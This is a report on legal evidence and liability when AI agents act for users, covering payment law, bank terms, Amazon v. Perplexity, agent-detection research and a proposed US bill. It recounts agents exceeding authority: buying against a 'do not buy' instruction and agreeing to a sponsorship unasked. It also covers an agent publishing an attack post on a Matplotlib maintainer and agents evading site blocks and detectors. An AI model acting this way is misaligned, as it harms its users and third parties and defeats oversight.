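| Shop | the account, the session or application, the order, the delivery address | Did the order come through this user's account, and how? |
| Payment service | the card or bank account, the amount, the shop, any security check | Did money move, and was the payment method valid? |
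| User | the visible chat, emails, bank statements, screenshots | What did the user see, and when did they object? |

All of these records can be accurate. The order came through the user's account, the card was valid, and the user said not to buy. But Luitel argues that nothing in the records connects the charge to the task the user gave the agent.

Matching the records by hand is possible but awkward, because each company uses its own identifier. The shop has an order number, the payment service has a transaction number, and the agent provider has a session number. The shop may recognise the provider without knowing which of its agents placed the order. An investigator can still look for a $27 order at 19:14 and a $27 charge soon afterwards. This is harder if the agent bought several shirts at the same price, or if the shop charges the card only when it posts the parcel two days later.

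Even a perfect match would only lead the investigator to the right entry in the provider's log. That entry matters most because the shop and the payment service never received the instruction. The provider is also the company with the most to lose if the log shows that its agent ignored the user. The user may have a screenshot of the instruction, but the shop could reasonably ask whether it is genuine and whether the user later changed their mind. A signed record of the instruction, sent with the order, would help answer both questions.

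The provider's log can also complicate the user's story, for example by showing that months earlier the user switched on a setting that let the agent make purchases under $50. A specific instruction should normally override a general setting, but a court would want to see both, with their dates. Screenshots of the pages the agent visited could matter too. If they show that the agent pressed a button labelled "Continue" and the shop treated that as an order, the shop's design may be partly to blame.

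### What Sebastian Heyneman's agent could agree to

The shirt is an easy case in one respect, because the user said "do not buy". Heyneman, whose agent committed him to the 24,000-franc sponsorship at Davos, seems to have given no instruction either way. Yao, who relies on a March 2026 report in The New York Times, thinks the agent went beyond what Heyneman had authorised, but accepts that permission for broad outreach can support either conclusion. The crucial question for Yao is whether the agent ever asked Heyneman about the sponsorship before agreeing to it.

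The Swiss businessman should have copies of the messages the agent sent him, so there is probably little doubt about what it wrote. But he couldn't see what Heyneman had told the agent, only that someone or something had accepted on Heyneman's behalf.

American agency law, which covers people who act for others, separates these two points of view. Frankfurt Kurnit expects courts to apply its categories to AI agents, and each depends on different records:

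- Actual authority depends on what the user told the agent, directly or through settings and past practice. The agent provider holds most of this evidence.
- Apparent authority depends on whether the other side reasonably believed that the agent had permission, because of something the user did. The messages that the businessman received would matter here, as would any sign that Heyneman had presented the agent as his representative.
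- Ratification means that the user knowingly accepted the benefits of an unauthorised deal afterwards. This depends on what Heyneman did the next morning.

The organisers threatened to bar Heyneman from the event, and he ended up paying a much smaller sum to attend. Someone could argue that he had accepted part of the deal, but a payment under that kind of pressure is weak evidence that he approved a sponsorship. (Swiss law might govern the agreement anyway, and a Swiss court could see it differently.)

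A user can therefore prove that the agent lacked actual authority and still be bound, because the other side had good reason to rely on the agent. Payment law wouldn't have helped Heyneman much either, because he made the payment himself, even though the agent made the promise in his name.

### Histories, retention and deletion

Most users will start with the history in the agent's app, such as the one in Meta's Muse. It may help them follow the agent's progress but leave out what they would need in a dispute. An entry such as "Ordered shirt, $27" doesn't show the exact instruction, the permissions in force, the time of each command or any confirmation the agent asked for. The provider may hold those details without displaying them, so the user can try an access request.

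How long the details last depends on the provider. Under policies from 2025, OpenAI kept deleted chats and screenshots from Operator, a browser agent it has since retired, for up to 90 days, compared with 30 for ordinary ChatGPT conversations. Google deleted users' Gemini activity after 18 months by default. It kept conversations for up to three years if human reviewers had read them, even if the user deleted them, but it disconnected them from the user's account, which makes them of little use to that user in a dispute. Providers revise these policies often, so a user should check the current one soon after something goes wrong.

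A user who deletes the agent's chat may destroy their best evidence. Suppose the agent buys the shirt on 2 November, the user deletes the conversation on 5 November, and the provider erases deleted chats within 30 days. The user's bank sends its statement on 30 November. In the US, the user generally has 60 days from then, until 29 January, to report an unauthorised debit. But the instruction not to buy may be gone by 5 December, while the shop still has a record of the order and the bank still has a record of the charge. In the EU, where people can have up to 13 months to report an unauthorised payment, the time between the chat's erasure and the reporting deadline could be much longer.

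Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, published in November 2026, advises people whose agent made an unwanted purchase to contact the bank, dispute the charge in writing, revoke the agent's access and take screenshots of all transactions. A screenshot of the instruction to the agent would also be useful, since the bank already has the transactions. Revoking a token stops the agent from using it again but normally doesn't change the existing logs.

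### Who has to prove authorisation in the United States

Payment law favours users more than the rules for an ordinary compensation claim do. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act covers debit cards and transfers from bank accounts. Its section *Consumer liability*, in the U.S. Code, puts the burden on the bank to show that a disputed transfer was authorised.

If the bank can't show that, the customer normally loses no more than $50. The limit rises to $500 if the customer doesn't report a lost or stolen card or password within two business days of noticing and the bank proves that a report by then would have prevented the loss. A customer who waits more than 60 days after the statement to report can lose more if the bank proves that an earlier report would have prevented the later losses.

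The difficulty is the meaning of "unauthorized". *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's rule under the Act, counts a transfer as unauthorized only if someone other than the customer started it without actual authority and the customer received no benefit from it. The definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom the customer gave the card, code or other means of access, unless the customer has told the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorized.

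The official commentary on the rule gives the example of a family member or co-worker who has permission to make transfers and exceeds it. The customer is "fully liable" for those transfers. A bank would say that an agent is like the co-worker because the user gave it access and it went too far, and that the user should have chosen a better agent or watched it more closely.

Users have several possible replies, and some are better than others.

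A customer could argue that the exclusion for people with access doesn't apply to an agent, because an agent is software and the rule defines a person as a human being or an organisation. But this argument would probably hurt the customer, because a transfer is unauthorised only if "a person other than the consumer" starts it. If the agent isn't a person, a court could decide that the customer started the transfer using a tool, and the customer would lose. Or it could decide that the agent provider, which is an organisation, started it. The question would then again be whether the customer had given the provider the means of access.

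A more promising reply is that the user never gave the agent a "means of access" to the bank account. The rule covers a card, code or other means that the customer can use to start a transfer. In the shirt example, the user may have saved a debit card with the shop and given the agent only a token for the shop account. The agent never received the card, and the customer can't use the token themselves, so the reply is at least arguable. It is much harder to argue if the user typed their bank password into the agent's browser.

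The user could also argue that the commentary is about people who exceed a permission to make transfers, whereas this agent had permission only to search. That distinction seems fair, but it isn't in the rule's exclusion, which applies to anyone who received the means of access from the customer.

A bank could also argue that a customer who keeps the shirt has benefited from the purchase. Returning it would weaken that argument, and for $27 a refund from the shop is probably the best remedy anyway. When an agent has wired $40,000 to the wrong person, there is nothing to return and no shop to give a refund.

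The user's position is stronger if a criminal took over the agent. Under the commentary, a transfer is unauthorised if the person who made it obtained the means of access from the customer through fraud or robbery. A bank might reply that the criminal tricked the agent, not the customer. To decide, a court would need to know how the takeover happened, and the evidence would probably be in the provider's log.

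The burden of proof may therefore help the user less than it seems. A bank can show from its own records that someone used valid login details. If it also shows that the customer had given those details to an agent, the customer may have to argue that the exclusion shouldn't apply, and the most useful evidence is held by a company that isn't part of the dispute.

Users should also tell the bank when they stop using an agent, because the exclusion ends only with that notice. Disconnecting the agent in its own app may not notify the bank.

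Credit cards come under a different law, the Truth in Lending Act, which also makes the card issuer prove that a charge was authorised and limits the cardholder's loss to $50 if it wasn't. But apparent authority counts here as well as actual authority, which could hurt a user whose agent looked authorised to the shop. Cardholders can also dispute charges for goods they didn't accept, and for someone who refuses the parcel, that may be simpler than arguing that the charge was unauthorised. According to Kiplinger, American Express is the only credit card provider that currently offers protection against incorrect AI purchases.

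### What the banks told their customers

In October 2026 several large American banks limited what outside agents could do. *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that four of the biggest now turn away agents that use a customer's login. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) says that Citi still lets some outside services read account information. Bank of America said it would keep its limits while it worked out who would be liable for payments that AI authorises. It also wants a human to approve money leaving an account, and wants customers to be able to trace funds that an agent has moved.

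These concerns are sensible, but the banks also have a commercial interest. They have told regulators that agents could move customers' idle deposits into products that pay more interest.

In November the focus shifted to who is liable when an agent gets into an account anyway. *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (Michelle, 2026) describes warnings from several major banks. The clearest example is a new section in Citi's online user agreement (Citi, 2026), which cautions customers against using outside agents at all. If a customer still gives one access, Citi will treat everything the agent does as authorised, even if its actions "conflict with any prompts or other instructions". It will do the same if the login details leak from the agent to somebody else. Citi accepts no duty to investigate whether the agent had permission, and makes the customer responsible for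 monitoring it.

Another clause in the same agreement makes the bank's records "conclusive" about anything done with the customer's login, unless there is substantial evidence to the contrary. If a customer's agent did more than the customer authorized, much of that evidence would be in the agent provider's log.

Some of this probably wouldn't hold up for consumers. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act doesn't let banks use a contract to take away the rights it gives, and it requires them to investigate when a customer reports an unauthorised transfer. Citi's clause on agents that exceed their authority also makes an exception for what the law provides. If the law counts a transfer as unauthorised, Citi's terms can't change that. But if the bank's reading of the exclusion is right, the new terms mostly describe existing law. The part about leaked login details looks weakest, because a thief who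 steals a password from an agent didn't receive it from the customer.

JPMorgan Chase's terms also make users responsible for an agent that misinterprets instructions or exceeds its authority. Yet Mike Lozanoff, who runs the bank's services for merchants, told Payments Dive that it wasn't clear who would have to fix a purchase that an agent made by mistake. "The rules here are not fully formed yet," he said. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that lawyers expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law.

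PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported in December that regulators were looking at whether banks' liability terms for agents were unfair. In New York, the acting head of the state's financial regulator had said in June that her agency was working out how its existing protections should apply, according to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York’s Financial Regulator Turns its Attention to Agentic Commerce*.

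The banks' best argument against refunding purchases that customers blame on an agent is that they can't see what the customer told the agent to do. If they had to refund every such purchase, some people would buy things, regret it and blame the agent, and the bank couldn't check. But the customer can't inspect the agent's software or the provider's full log either. At a banking conference in November, a New York enforcement attorney suggested that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). When the log shows a clear breach, making the provider pay seems better than making the bank or the customer pay, because the provider holds the log and could have made the agent ask before buying. However, the rules on unauthorised transfers deal mainly with the bank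 and its customer, so the customer would probably have to sue the provider separately.

### The European rule on recorded payments

Article 72 of the EU's Payment Services Directive has a similar rule. If a customer denies authorising a payment, the payment provider must prove that the payment passed its security checks, that it recorded the payment accurately and that no technical fault affected it. Unlike the American Act, the directive states explicitly that the recorded use of a card or login is "not necessarily" enough to prove that the customer authorised the payment. A clause like Citi's, which makes the bank's records conclusive, would be hard to reconcile with that.

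Suppose the shirt costs €27 and the user lives in Germany. The user would argue that a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it, and that they consented only to a search. The bank would argue that the user consented in the agreed way by giving the agent a working payment method. Article 72 helps the user dispute the claim that the login alone proves the payment was authorised, but it doesn't specify whether consent to use an agent covers everything the agent does. The word "necessarily" also allows a court to find the bank's record sufficient in a particular case.

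If the payment was unauthorised, the customer can normally lose at most €50. The limit doesn't apply if they were grossly negligent with their security details. A bank could argue that typing a password into an unknown agent was grossly negligent, but it would have to provide evidence of the negligence.

Larger purchases should cause fewer of these disputes in the EU, because customers usually have to confirm online payments in two ways, such as with a phone and a fingerprint. That confirmation has to be tied to the amount and the recipient, so if the user approved "€400 to this shop" on their phone, the bank has good evidence about that specific payment. But banks can skip the check for many online payments of up to €30, so the shirt might go through without it.

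The directive also covers cases where more than one company holds evidence. A licensed payment initiation service, which starts payments from customers' bank accounts, must prove that its own part of the process worked properly. An agent provider with this licence would therefore have to produce some of its own records. However, the duty covers the security checks and the accuracy of the payment record, and may not extend to what the user told the agent.

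The EU is replacing the directive. Parliament and the national governments agreed on a new Payment Services Regulation in November 2025, and a parliamentary committee approved the deal on 5 May 2026 (Agence Europe, *MEPs in committee approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform*, 2026). The regulation was still awaiting formal adoption on 18 May (Council of the European Union, *Council's position in view of the adoption of the proposal*, 2026). According to PwC, the new rules will apply 21 months after they enter into force, so they can't apply before February 2028. Until then, a European bank and a customer who disagree about an agent's purchase will have to rely on Article 72, which the EU adopted in 2015.

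## Telling an agent from its user without the agent provider's log

A shop that wants to know whether a customer or an AI agent placed an order usually can't see the agent provider's log, and neither can someone an agent has harmed. They have to rely on the evidence that reached them, such as clicks, network addresses, times and the wording of a message.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity's Comet browser has an assistant that shops on Amazon in the customer's logged-in session. According to Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026), Amazon sued in November 2025, alleging that Comet used an AI agent to log in to customers' accounts. Amazon complained that the agent appeared on its servers as an ordinary customer's browser.

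Browsers send a "user-agent string", a line of text that identifies the software, with every request. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before the release of its Comet browser that Perplexity's AI products weren't authorised to use the store. Perplexity then declined to use a string that would have let Amazon identify and block Comet's assistant. Agent providers have a reason to refuse, since a store that doesn't want agents can stop any that identify themselves from buying.

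Perplexity answered that an agent acts with its user's rights. It told the appeals court that an agent sent to shop on Amazon does the same thing as a person who visits with a browser, according to Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026).

Amazon and Perplexity don't seem to have disagreed much about what the software did. According to the appeals court's opinion, quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Amazon could cite those instructions as evidence that Perplexity was operating in its store, while Perplexity could point out that nothing happened until a user asked.

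Amazon has little evidence of its own because the screenshots and instructions travel between the customer's computer and Perplexity, and Amazon receives only the resulting clicks. According to an investor news item, *Amazon Wins Injunction Blocking AI Shopping Agent, Orders Customer Data Deletion*, Perplexity bypassed a technical block by Amazon in August 2025. If so, Amazon could recognise the agent well enough to stop it, but only until Perplexity changed something.

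On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit vacated the March injunction, which had rested on Comet's lack of permission from Amazon. It was the first federal appeals court to apply the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law, to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the judges thought Amazon was unlikely to win under that law because the user, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's computers.

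Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but the Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place on 10 September (date from MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The lawsuit goes back to the district court, and Comet can keep shopping in the meantime. So Perplexity has less reason to switch to delegated tokens, which would give Amazon better records.

A shop would be stretching this ruling if it quoted it to a customer who disputes an agent's purchase. According to Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction*, the judges limited their decision to the facts before them. The question of who accessed a computer is also separate from who chose the item or agreed to pay for it.

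### The agent that attacked a maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. In February 2026 he rejected a code change from the GitHub account crabby-rathbun because the project requires a human in the loop for new contributions. The account replied with a link to a blog post of about 1,100 words that attacked him by name.

Shambaugh could see the account's public activity and its blog, but not what anyone had told the agent to do. The profile had a row of crab, shrimp and lobster emoji, which Willison (2026) took as a hint that the account ran on OpenClaw, the personal agent software.

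In the blog series *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh worked out, with a reader's help, when the account had been active. It had worked day and night for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and published the attack eight hours in. He also plotted its activity by time of day to look for clues about how the agent was operating, but learned little, because the agent was mostly responding to other people and the plot seemed to show when Americans were awake.

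About a week after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously and called the agent a social experiment. The operator claimed not to have ordered the post or read it before publication, and to have sent mostly short messages such as "you respond, dont ask me". After the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator told it to "act more professional". The operator also shared the file that set the agent's personality, which the agent could edit. The file included the line "Don't stand down", but the operator didn't know when that line had appeared.

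Shambaugh then gave his odds for three explanations:

| Explanation | Odds | Some of the evidence he gave for it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acted without direction | 75% | research and long posts too fast for a person; a later apology and no further attacks |
| The operator ordered or approved the attack | 20% | the operator could message the agent throughout, and stayed anonymous |
| A person wrote it or prompted a chatbot by hand | 5% | nobody had seen an attack like this from an agent before |

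The 59 hours of activity are strong evidence against a person doing everything by hand. But an agent would have worked through the night whether or not its operator had sent it one sentence telling it to retaliate, so the activity barely helps to distinguish the explanation Shambaugh gave 75% from the one he gave 20%. To choose between those, he had to rely largely on what the operator and the agent said about themselves. His odds are a careful judgement, but another reasonable person could have given the second explanation 40%.

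Some people read the evidence differently. Before the operator came forward, Gizmodo's *It's Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied* argued that the evidence pointed to an agent someone had directed. A reader commenting on Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026) objected that nobody could call the agent autonomous without seeing the prompt. Yao, who also discusses the case, would use the interaction log as the main evidence, but nobody outside had it.

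It is probably too late to get the full log. The operator deleted the agent's virtual machine, "rendering internal structure unrecoverable", according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026). Shambaugh had asked GitHub to keep the account as a public record, but the operator's messages were never on GitHub. The companies whose models the agent used may have kept some of those messages, but the operator had switched between several providers, so no single company had the whole history.

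Shambaugh thinks it matters less than people assume whether the user or the agent chose to attack, because easy, untraceable harassment is bad either way. That's a fair warning to the public, but the difference could matter a lot in a lawsuit, since ordering an attack is worse than failing to supervise an agent.

### Posting times on Moltbook

When giving his odds, Shambaugh mentioned an estimate that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The figure comes from *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026), but it measures something else.

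Moltbook's agents ran on OpenClaw, which wakes an agent on a regular "heartbeat". On Moltbook the minimum interval was four hours. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post at fairly even intervals, and that a person who prompted it would disturb the rhythm. The measure is the coefficient of variation:

coefficient = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap

Suppose a steady account posts after gaps of 4, 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours, and an erratic one after gaps of 0.1, 0.2, 11, 0.7 and 8 hours. The gaps average four hours for both accounts, but the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) is about 0.16 for the steady account and 1.15 for the erratic one. Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced.

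The data covered 14 days, with 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments from 55,932 accounts. Only 9,838 accounts had posted at least five times, the minimum for classification. Of those, 15.3% were labeled autonomous, 54.8% human-influenced and 29.9% unclear. The human-influenced group was about 5,400 accounts, or roughly a tenth of the total. That label would also cover an owner who sometimes told a real agent to post, so it does not show that a human was posing as a bot.

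A bigger problem is that Li did not know the right answer for any of the accounts. The main check used a security shutdown, after which every operator had to reconnect their agent by hand. Li reports that human-influenced accounts returned first, on the evidence that 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing. But another passage contradicts this, saying that heartbeat-driven agents returned first because they needed no manual reconnection. Li also says the shutdown lasted 44 hours, although the start and end times in the paper are almost 68 hours apart.

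Irregular timing may not be a sign of a human. *Form Without Function* (2026) found that 99 of 100 highly active Moltbook agents acted at irregular intervals. The typical gap between actions was under four minutes, so the paper concluded that they were automated. Its measure included comments, while Li used only posts, but the result still makes it risky to infer from irregular timing that a human acted.

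Posting volume is better evidence of automation. The busiest account in *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) published 6,384 posts in 15 days, or about one every three and a half minutes around the clock. That rate shows that software did the posting, but not whether a person directed it. An agent whose operator told it once to attack somebody, then left it to run on its scheduled heartbeat, would look autonomous by Li's measure.

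### What a website can observe

A shop or bank has more to go on than posting times, because it can record how a visitor uses its pages. These are the main kinds of outside evidence:

| Evidence | What it is worth | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Declared identity | strong if the agent identifies itself and the site can verify it | agents can stay silent, and people can pretend to be agents |
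| Network address | an address in a data centre suggests software | an agent on the user's laptop has the user's home address, and some people use VPNs |
| Browser details | can identify some agents | several agents may look the same, or look like a person's browser |
| Typing, scrolling and mouse movement | the best evidence at present | agents can change, and some people use no mouse |
| Activity around the clock | counts against one person working by hand | doesn't show who gave the orders |

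*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) tested several of these signals on a website built for the study. Seven browsing agents, including Comet, booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum on the site. Each agent made 1,000 visits. Fifty-six students did the same tasks on their own computers.

The agents were easy to tell from the students. The agents' pointers jumped straight to whatever they clicked, while the students' pointers moved across the screen. Comet pasted text into boxes instead of typing it. Other agents typed, but with gaps of a few milliseconds between keys.

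The researchers trained a classifier to identify each agent and the students. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both false alarms and misses, it scored 0.82 using browser details alone and 0.9994 using behaviour. Cloudflare's free bot-blocking tools fully stopped only one of the seven agents, Manus, probably because Manus identifies itself.

The behavioural score fell to between 0.63 and 0.80 on tasks that weren't in the classifier's training data. Adding browser details brought it back to between 0.93 and 0.97. An agent's maker could also remove many of the clues with an update, for example by moving the pointer along a curve, and Wang and colleagues expect an arms race.

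Mixed control also makes a dispute harder to settle than the study's test. Each visit in the study had one actor, but a customer may log in, let the agent fill the basket, and then take over. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) notes that existing detection systems assume traffic is either human or bot, and a visit like this is both. Even with browser details, the classifier also needed about a minute of activity to reach its best results, while the click on "buy" takes a fraction of a second.

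### Why a good detector still mislabels people

Suppose a shop has a detector that catches 99% of agents and wrongly flags 1% of people. The value of a flag depends on how common agents are. These are the results for 100,000 visits:

| Share of visits by agents | Agents flagged | People flagged | Chance that a flagged visitor is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| 1% | 990 | 990 | 50% |
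| 10% | 9,900 | 900 | 92% |
| 50% | 49,500 | 500 | 99% |
| 90% | 89,100 | 100 | 99.9% |

When only one visit in a thousand comes from an agent, about ten out of eleven flagged visitors are people, even though the detector still wrongly flags only 1% of people. Almost all visitors are people, so 1% of them far outnumber the agents.

As agents become more common, the detector's flags become more reliable and its "human" labels less reliable. If agents make 90% of 100,000 visits, the detector misses 900 agent visits and correctly clears 9,900 human ones, so about one in twelve visits it labels human comes from an agent. The risk of a person being wrongly flagged stays at 1% per visit on average, but in practice the errors would probably fall repeatedly on the same people, such as someone who uses only a keyboard because of a disability.

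A 1% error rate isn't especially pessimistic either. The classifier in *FP-Agent* that used both behaviour and browser details made no mistakes in its test, but the test included only about 109 human visits. A detector that wrongly flagged 2.7% of human visits would still have about a 5% chance of making no errors in 109 of them. The visits also came from only 56 students, who are unlikely to type like a 75-year-old with arthritis.

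In a dispute over a single order, the right starting point is the share of that customer's orders that their agent normally places, not the share of agents across the whole site. If the agent normally places half of them, a flag on the disputed order raises the chance that the agent placed it from 50% to 99%, assuming the detector works as well on that customer as on others. However, a customer who wants a refund could imitate an agent by pasting text and avoiding the mouse.

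### The privacy objection

To detect agents, a website has to monitor all its visitors. The script in *FP-Agent* recorded each visitor's typing, scrolling and mouse movement, along with details of their browser and computer, which yielded 468 separate measurements. A site can use the browser and computer details to recognise a person who has deleted their cookies. Typing rhythm can also help identify someone, and might reveal a tremor or an injury.

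The students in Wang and colleagues' study had agreed to take part, and the researchers disguised their network addresses before storing them. A shop might tell its customers about the monitoring only in a paragraph of its privacy policy. Most customers would gain nothing from the monitoring, because they don't use an agent or never dispute what theirs does.

Platforms can reply that they already collect much of this data to stop fraud, and bot-detection companies do use mouse and typing patterns on a large scale. But a platform might have to keep the data for months as evidence for a dispute, whereas it can discard data from a security check within minutes. The platform would also hold another record that its customers couldn't easily check.

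Having agents identify themselves, for instance with a cryptographic signature, would be less intrusive because it would leave everyone else alone. Such identification is voluntary so far, and Comet is one of four agents in the study that don't sign their requests.

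## Laws that would make agents keep records

Clicks and posting times can suggest that an agent placed an order, but they don't show what its user told it to do. A bill in the US Senate, the AI AGENT Act, would make providers keep a record of what their agents do and show it to the user. The EU already has a law on AI logs, but it doesn't cover most consumer agents.

### What the AI AGENT Act would require

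The AI AGENT Act of 2026 would make large online platforms admit agents from other companies, and would give those agents duties in return. Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) released a discussion draft for comment on 29 June, and Warner introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July. The official record (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*) lists him as the only sponsor and shows that the bill went to the commerce committee. It seems to have gone no further, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both houses pass it by then.

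The duties that the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes in S. 5051 are much the same as those in the June draft. Their details depend on the exact wording, which Warner may have changed before he introduced the bill.

The *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, a June draft from Senator Mark Warner's office, covers any "custodial user agent". This is software that a user has expressly authorised to deal with a large online platform on their behalf, in a way that is transparent, documented, limited in scope and revocable. A platform is large if it had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. An agent that dealt only with small shops would therefore have no duty to keep records, but one that also used Amazon probably would, perhaps even for its purchases elsewhere.

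Users who run an agent for themselves count as its provider, so someone running OpenClaw on a laptop would have the same duties as a large company.

Under the draft, the agent must "maintain real-time records of actions taken on the user's behalf" and give them to the user on request. This wording covers what the agent did, but not clearly what the user told it. In the example of the unwanted $27 shirt, the record would have to include the agent's order, but perhaps not the user's instruction "do not buy". This gap is serious because the draft also forbids agents to act against the user's "directions or reasonable expectations", and a user can't prove a breach of that duty without a record of the directions.

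Davis Wright Tremaine says the duty in S. 5051 covers "real-time auditable records". The draft mentions auditable records only in its section on technical standards, so Warner may have strengthened the duty, or the firm may have combined the two sections.

An exception covers records that the user has told the agent to delete. It protects privacy, but a user who clears a chat before noticing a strange charge would lose the right to the record, even if the provider still had a copy. The exception could also create a new dispute about who acted, because if someone else gets into the account and tells the agent to delete its history, the provider may see only a deletion request from the user's account.

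Providers can't remove any of these duties through a contract, their terms of service or the user's consent. This rule wouldn't affect Citi's clause treating everything an agent does as authorised, because that clause covers what a customer owes the bank, not what the agent owes its user.

A provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, before its agents could use a platform's interface. The FTC could let providers vouch for themselves at first, but it or an approved certifier would have to evaluate each registration within 180 days. The FTC would presume that a certified provider complied with the duties unless someone showed otherwise. A certifier couldn't get most of its revenue from one provider or platform, but it could get a third from each of three clients.

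The FTC could remove a provider from the register or seek fines, counting each affected user as a separate violation. The maximum civil penalty for knowingly breaking an FTC rule was about $53,000 in 2025, so a provider that kept no records for 1,000 users could in theory owe $53 million. The draft doesn't give users a right to sue.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would have 180 days to identify open technical standards, or to write model ones where none exist. These would have to cover:

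- permissions that are limited in scope and that the user can revoke
- checks on an agent's identity and registration
- immediate notice to the platform when a user revokes a permission
- auditable records of what agents do for users

The draft doesn't require agents to follow the NIST standards, but the FTC could probably add that requirement in the rules it would have to write within a year.

### Who could get the record

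The draft treats the people who might want the log very differently:

| Who wants the log | Can they demand it from the provider? | Can they use the Act's complaint procedure? |
|---|---|---|
| The user | yes | yes |
| The platform | no | yes |
| An injured stranger | no | no |

Read literally, the draft would also let a software agent file a complaint under this procedure, but would not let a person harmed by the agent file one.

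Matt Robb, whose address Muse gave to a Marketplace buyer, went through the agent's activity with Meta. Under this draft law, he could have demanded the record and checked it himself. It would have shown when Muse accepted the offer and sent the address, but it might not have included the permission screen at the centre of the dispute, where he chose "Allow Always". The draft also sets no deadline for the provider's answer and no format for the record, whereas the GDPR normally requires an answer to a request within a month.

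Suppose a customer demands a refund, and the shop wants to know whether the customer told the agent not to buy. The shop has no right to the log. The draft also bars agents from sharing user data except as reasonably necessary for the service the user delegated, and the user can't waive that restriction. A provider might therefore hesitate to send the shop the log even if the customer agreed. The customer could request the log and forward it, but the shop would have to trust that the customer hadn't removed anything.

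With the interface, the shop could at least see which agent placed each order that came through it. Davis Wright Tremaine compares the interface to a separate "door" for agents.

The injured stranger has the weakest position. The operator of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh ran it personally, and under the draft would have been both its user and its provider. The only person with a right to see the log would have been the person with the most reason to delete it, and the draft would have allowed the deletion. (GitHub may not have enough American users to count as a large platform anyway.)

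A stranger could still sue and ask for the log in discovery. A law requiring logs to be kept would help, because a missing log would look more suspicious. But the committee that wrote Rule 37(e), the federal rule on lost electronic evidence, warned that a duty to keep data under another law doesn't automatically create a duty to keep it for a particular lawsuit.

### What the bill leaves open

The draft has no retention period, and "real-time" describes only when the agent makes the record. In the shirt example, if the provider deleted its records after 30 days, the user would have no log for the last eight weeks in which they could dispute the charge. The FTC could set a retention period in its rules, and the deadlines for disputing payments would be a sensible minimum.

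The duty to keep records does not prevent the provider from changing an entry before handing it over, and the user could not tell if it had. The NIST standard on auditable records might deal with this if agents had to follow it.

The draft also doesn't require the companies' records to share an identifier, so matching them would still be awkward. Under the draft, an agent can pass a task to another company's agent only if the user expressly authorises it, and the second agent takes on the same duties, including keeping records. But neither agent has to record which entry in the other's log matches its own.

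Agents that work in the user's own browser could be the biggest gap. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the draft bill doesn't address an agent that controls the browser and deals with the platform "as" the user. The bill's definition of an agent may cover this, but the duty to register depends on using the platform's interface. Perplexity's Comet, for example, can shop on Amazon without such an interface, at least for now. A provider that didn't want to register would therefore have a reason to use the browser.

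Davis Wright Tremaine also points out that the bill does not settle who bears the loss when an agent acts without authorisation. The draft would create a group of federal agencies to propose ways of preventing harm from agents' fraud, misuse and mistakes, but the group's task covers only harm to businesses and the government, not consumers.

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, has announced plans for a bill that would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). To apply that rule, a court would need to know how the user had set up the agent and what the provider had built it to do. Without a duty to keep records, the user would have to get much of that evidence from the company they were blaming.

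At Hawley's hearing on 30 September, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a group that studies AI risks, recommended preserving agents' "chain of thought", the reasoning they write out as they work. These records could help show why an agent bought the shirt, which a list of actions can't. A model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect why it acted, but it is probably better evidence than an explanation the agent gives afterwards. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of fault. An injured person would then need less evidence about the company's conduct, but would still have to show that the agent caused the harm.

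### Why the EU's logging rules miss most consumer agents

The EU's AI Act sets a retention period for logs, but only for high-risk systems. Article 12 requires these systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events". Under Article 19, the company that provides the system must keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless another law, such as the GDPR, requires something different. Article 26 puts the same duty on organisations that use the system, but not on people who use it for personal, non-professional purposes.

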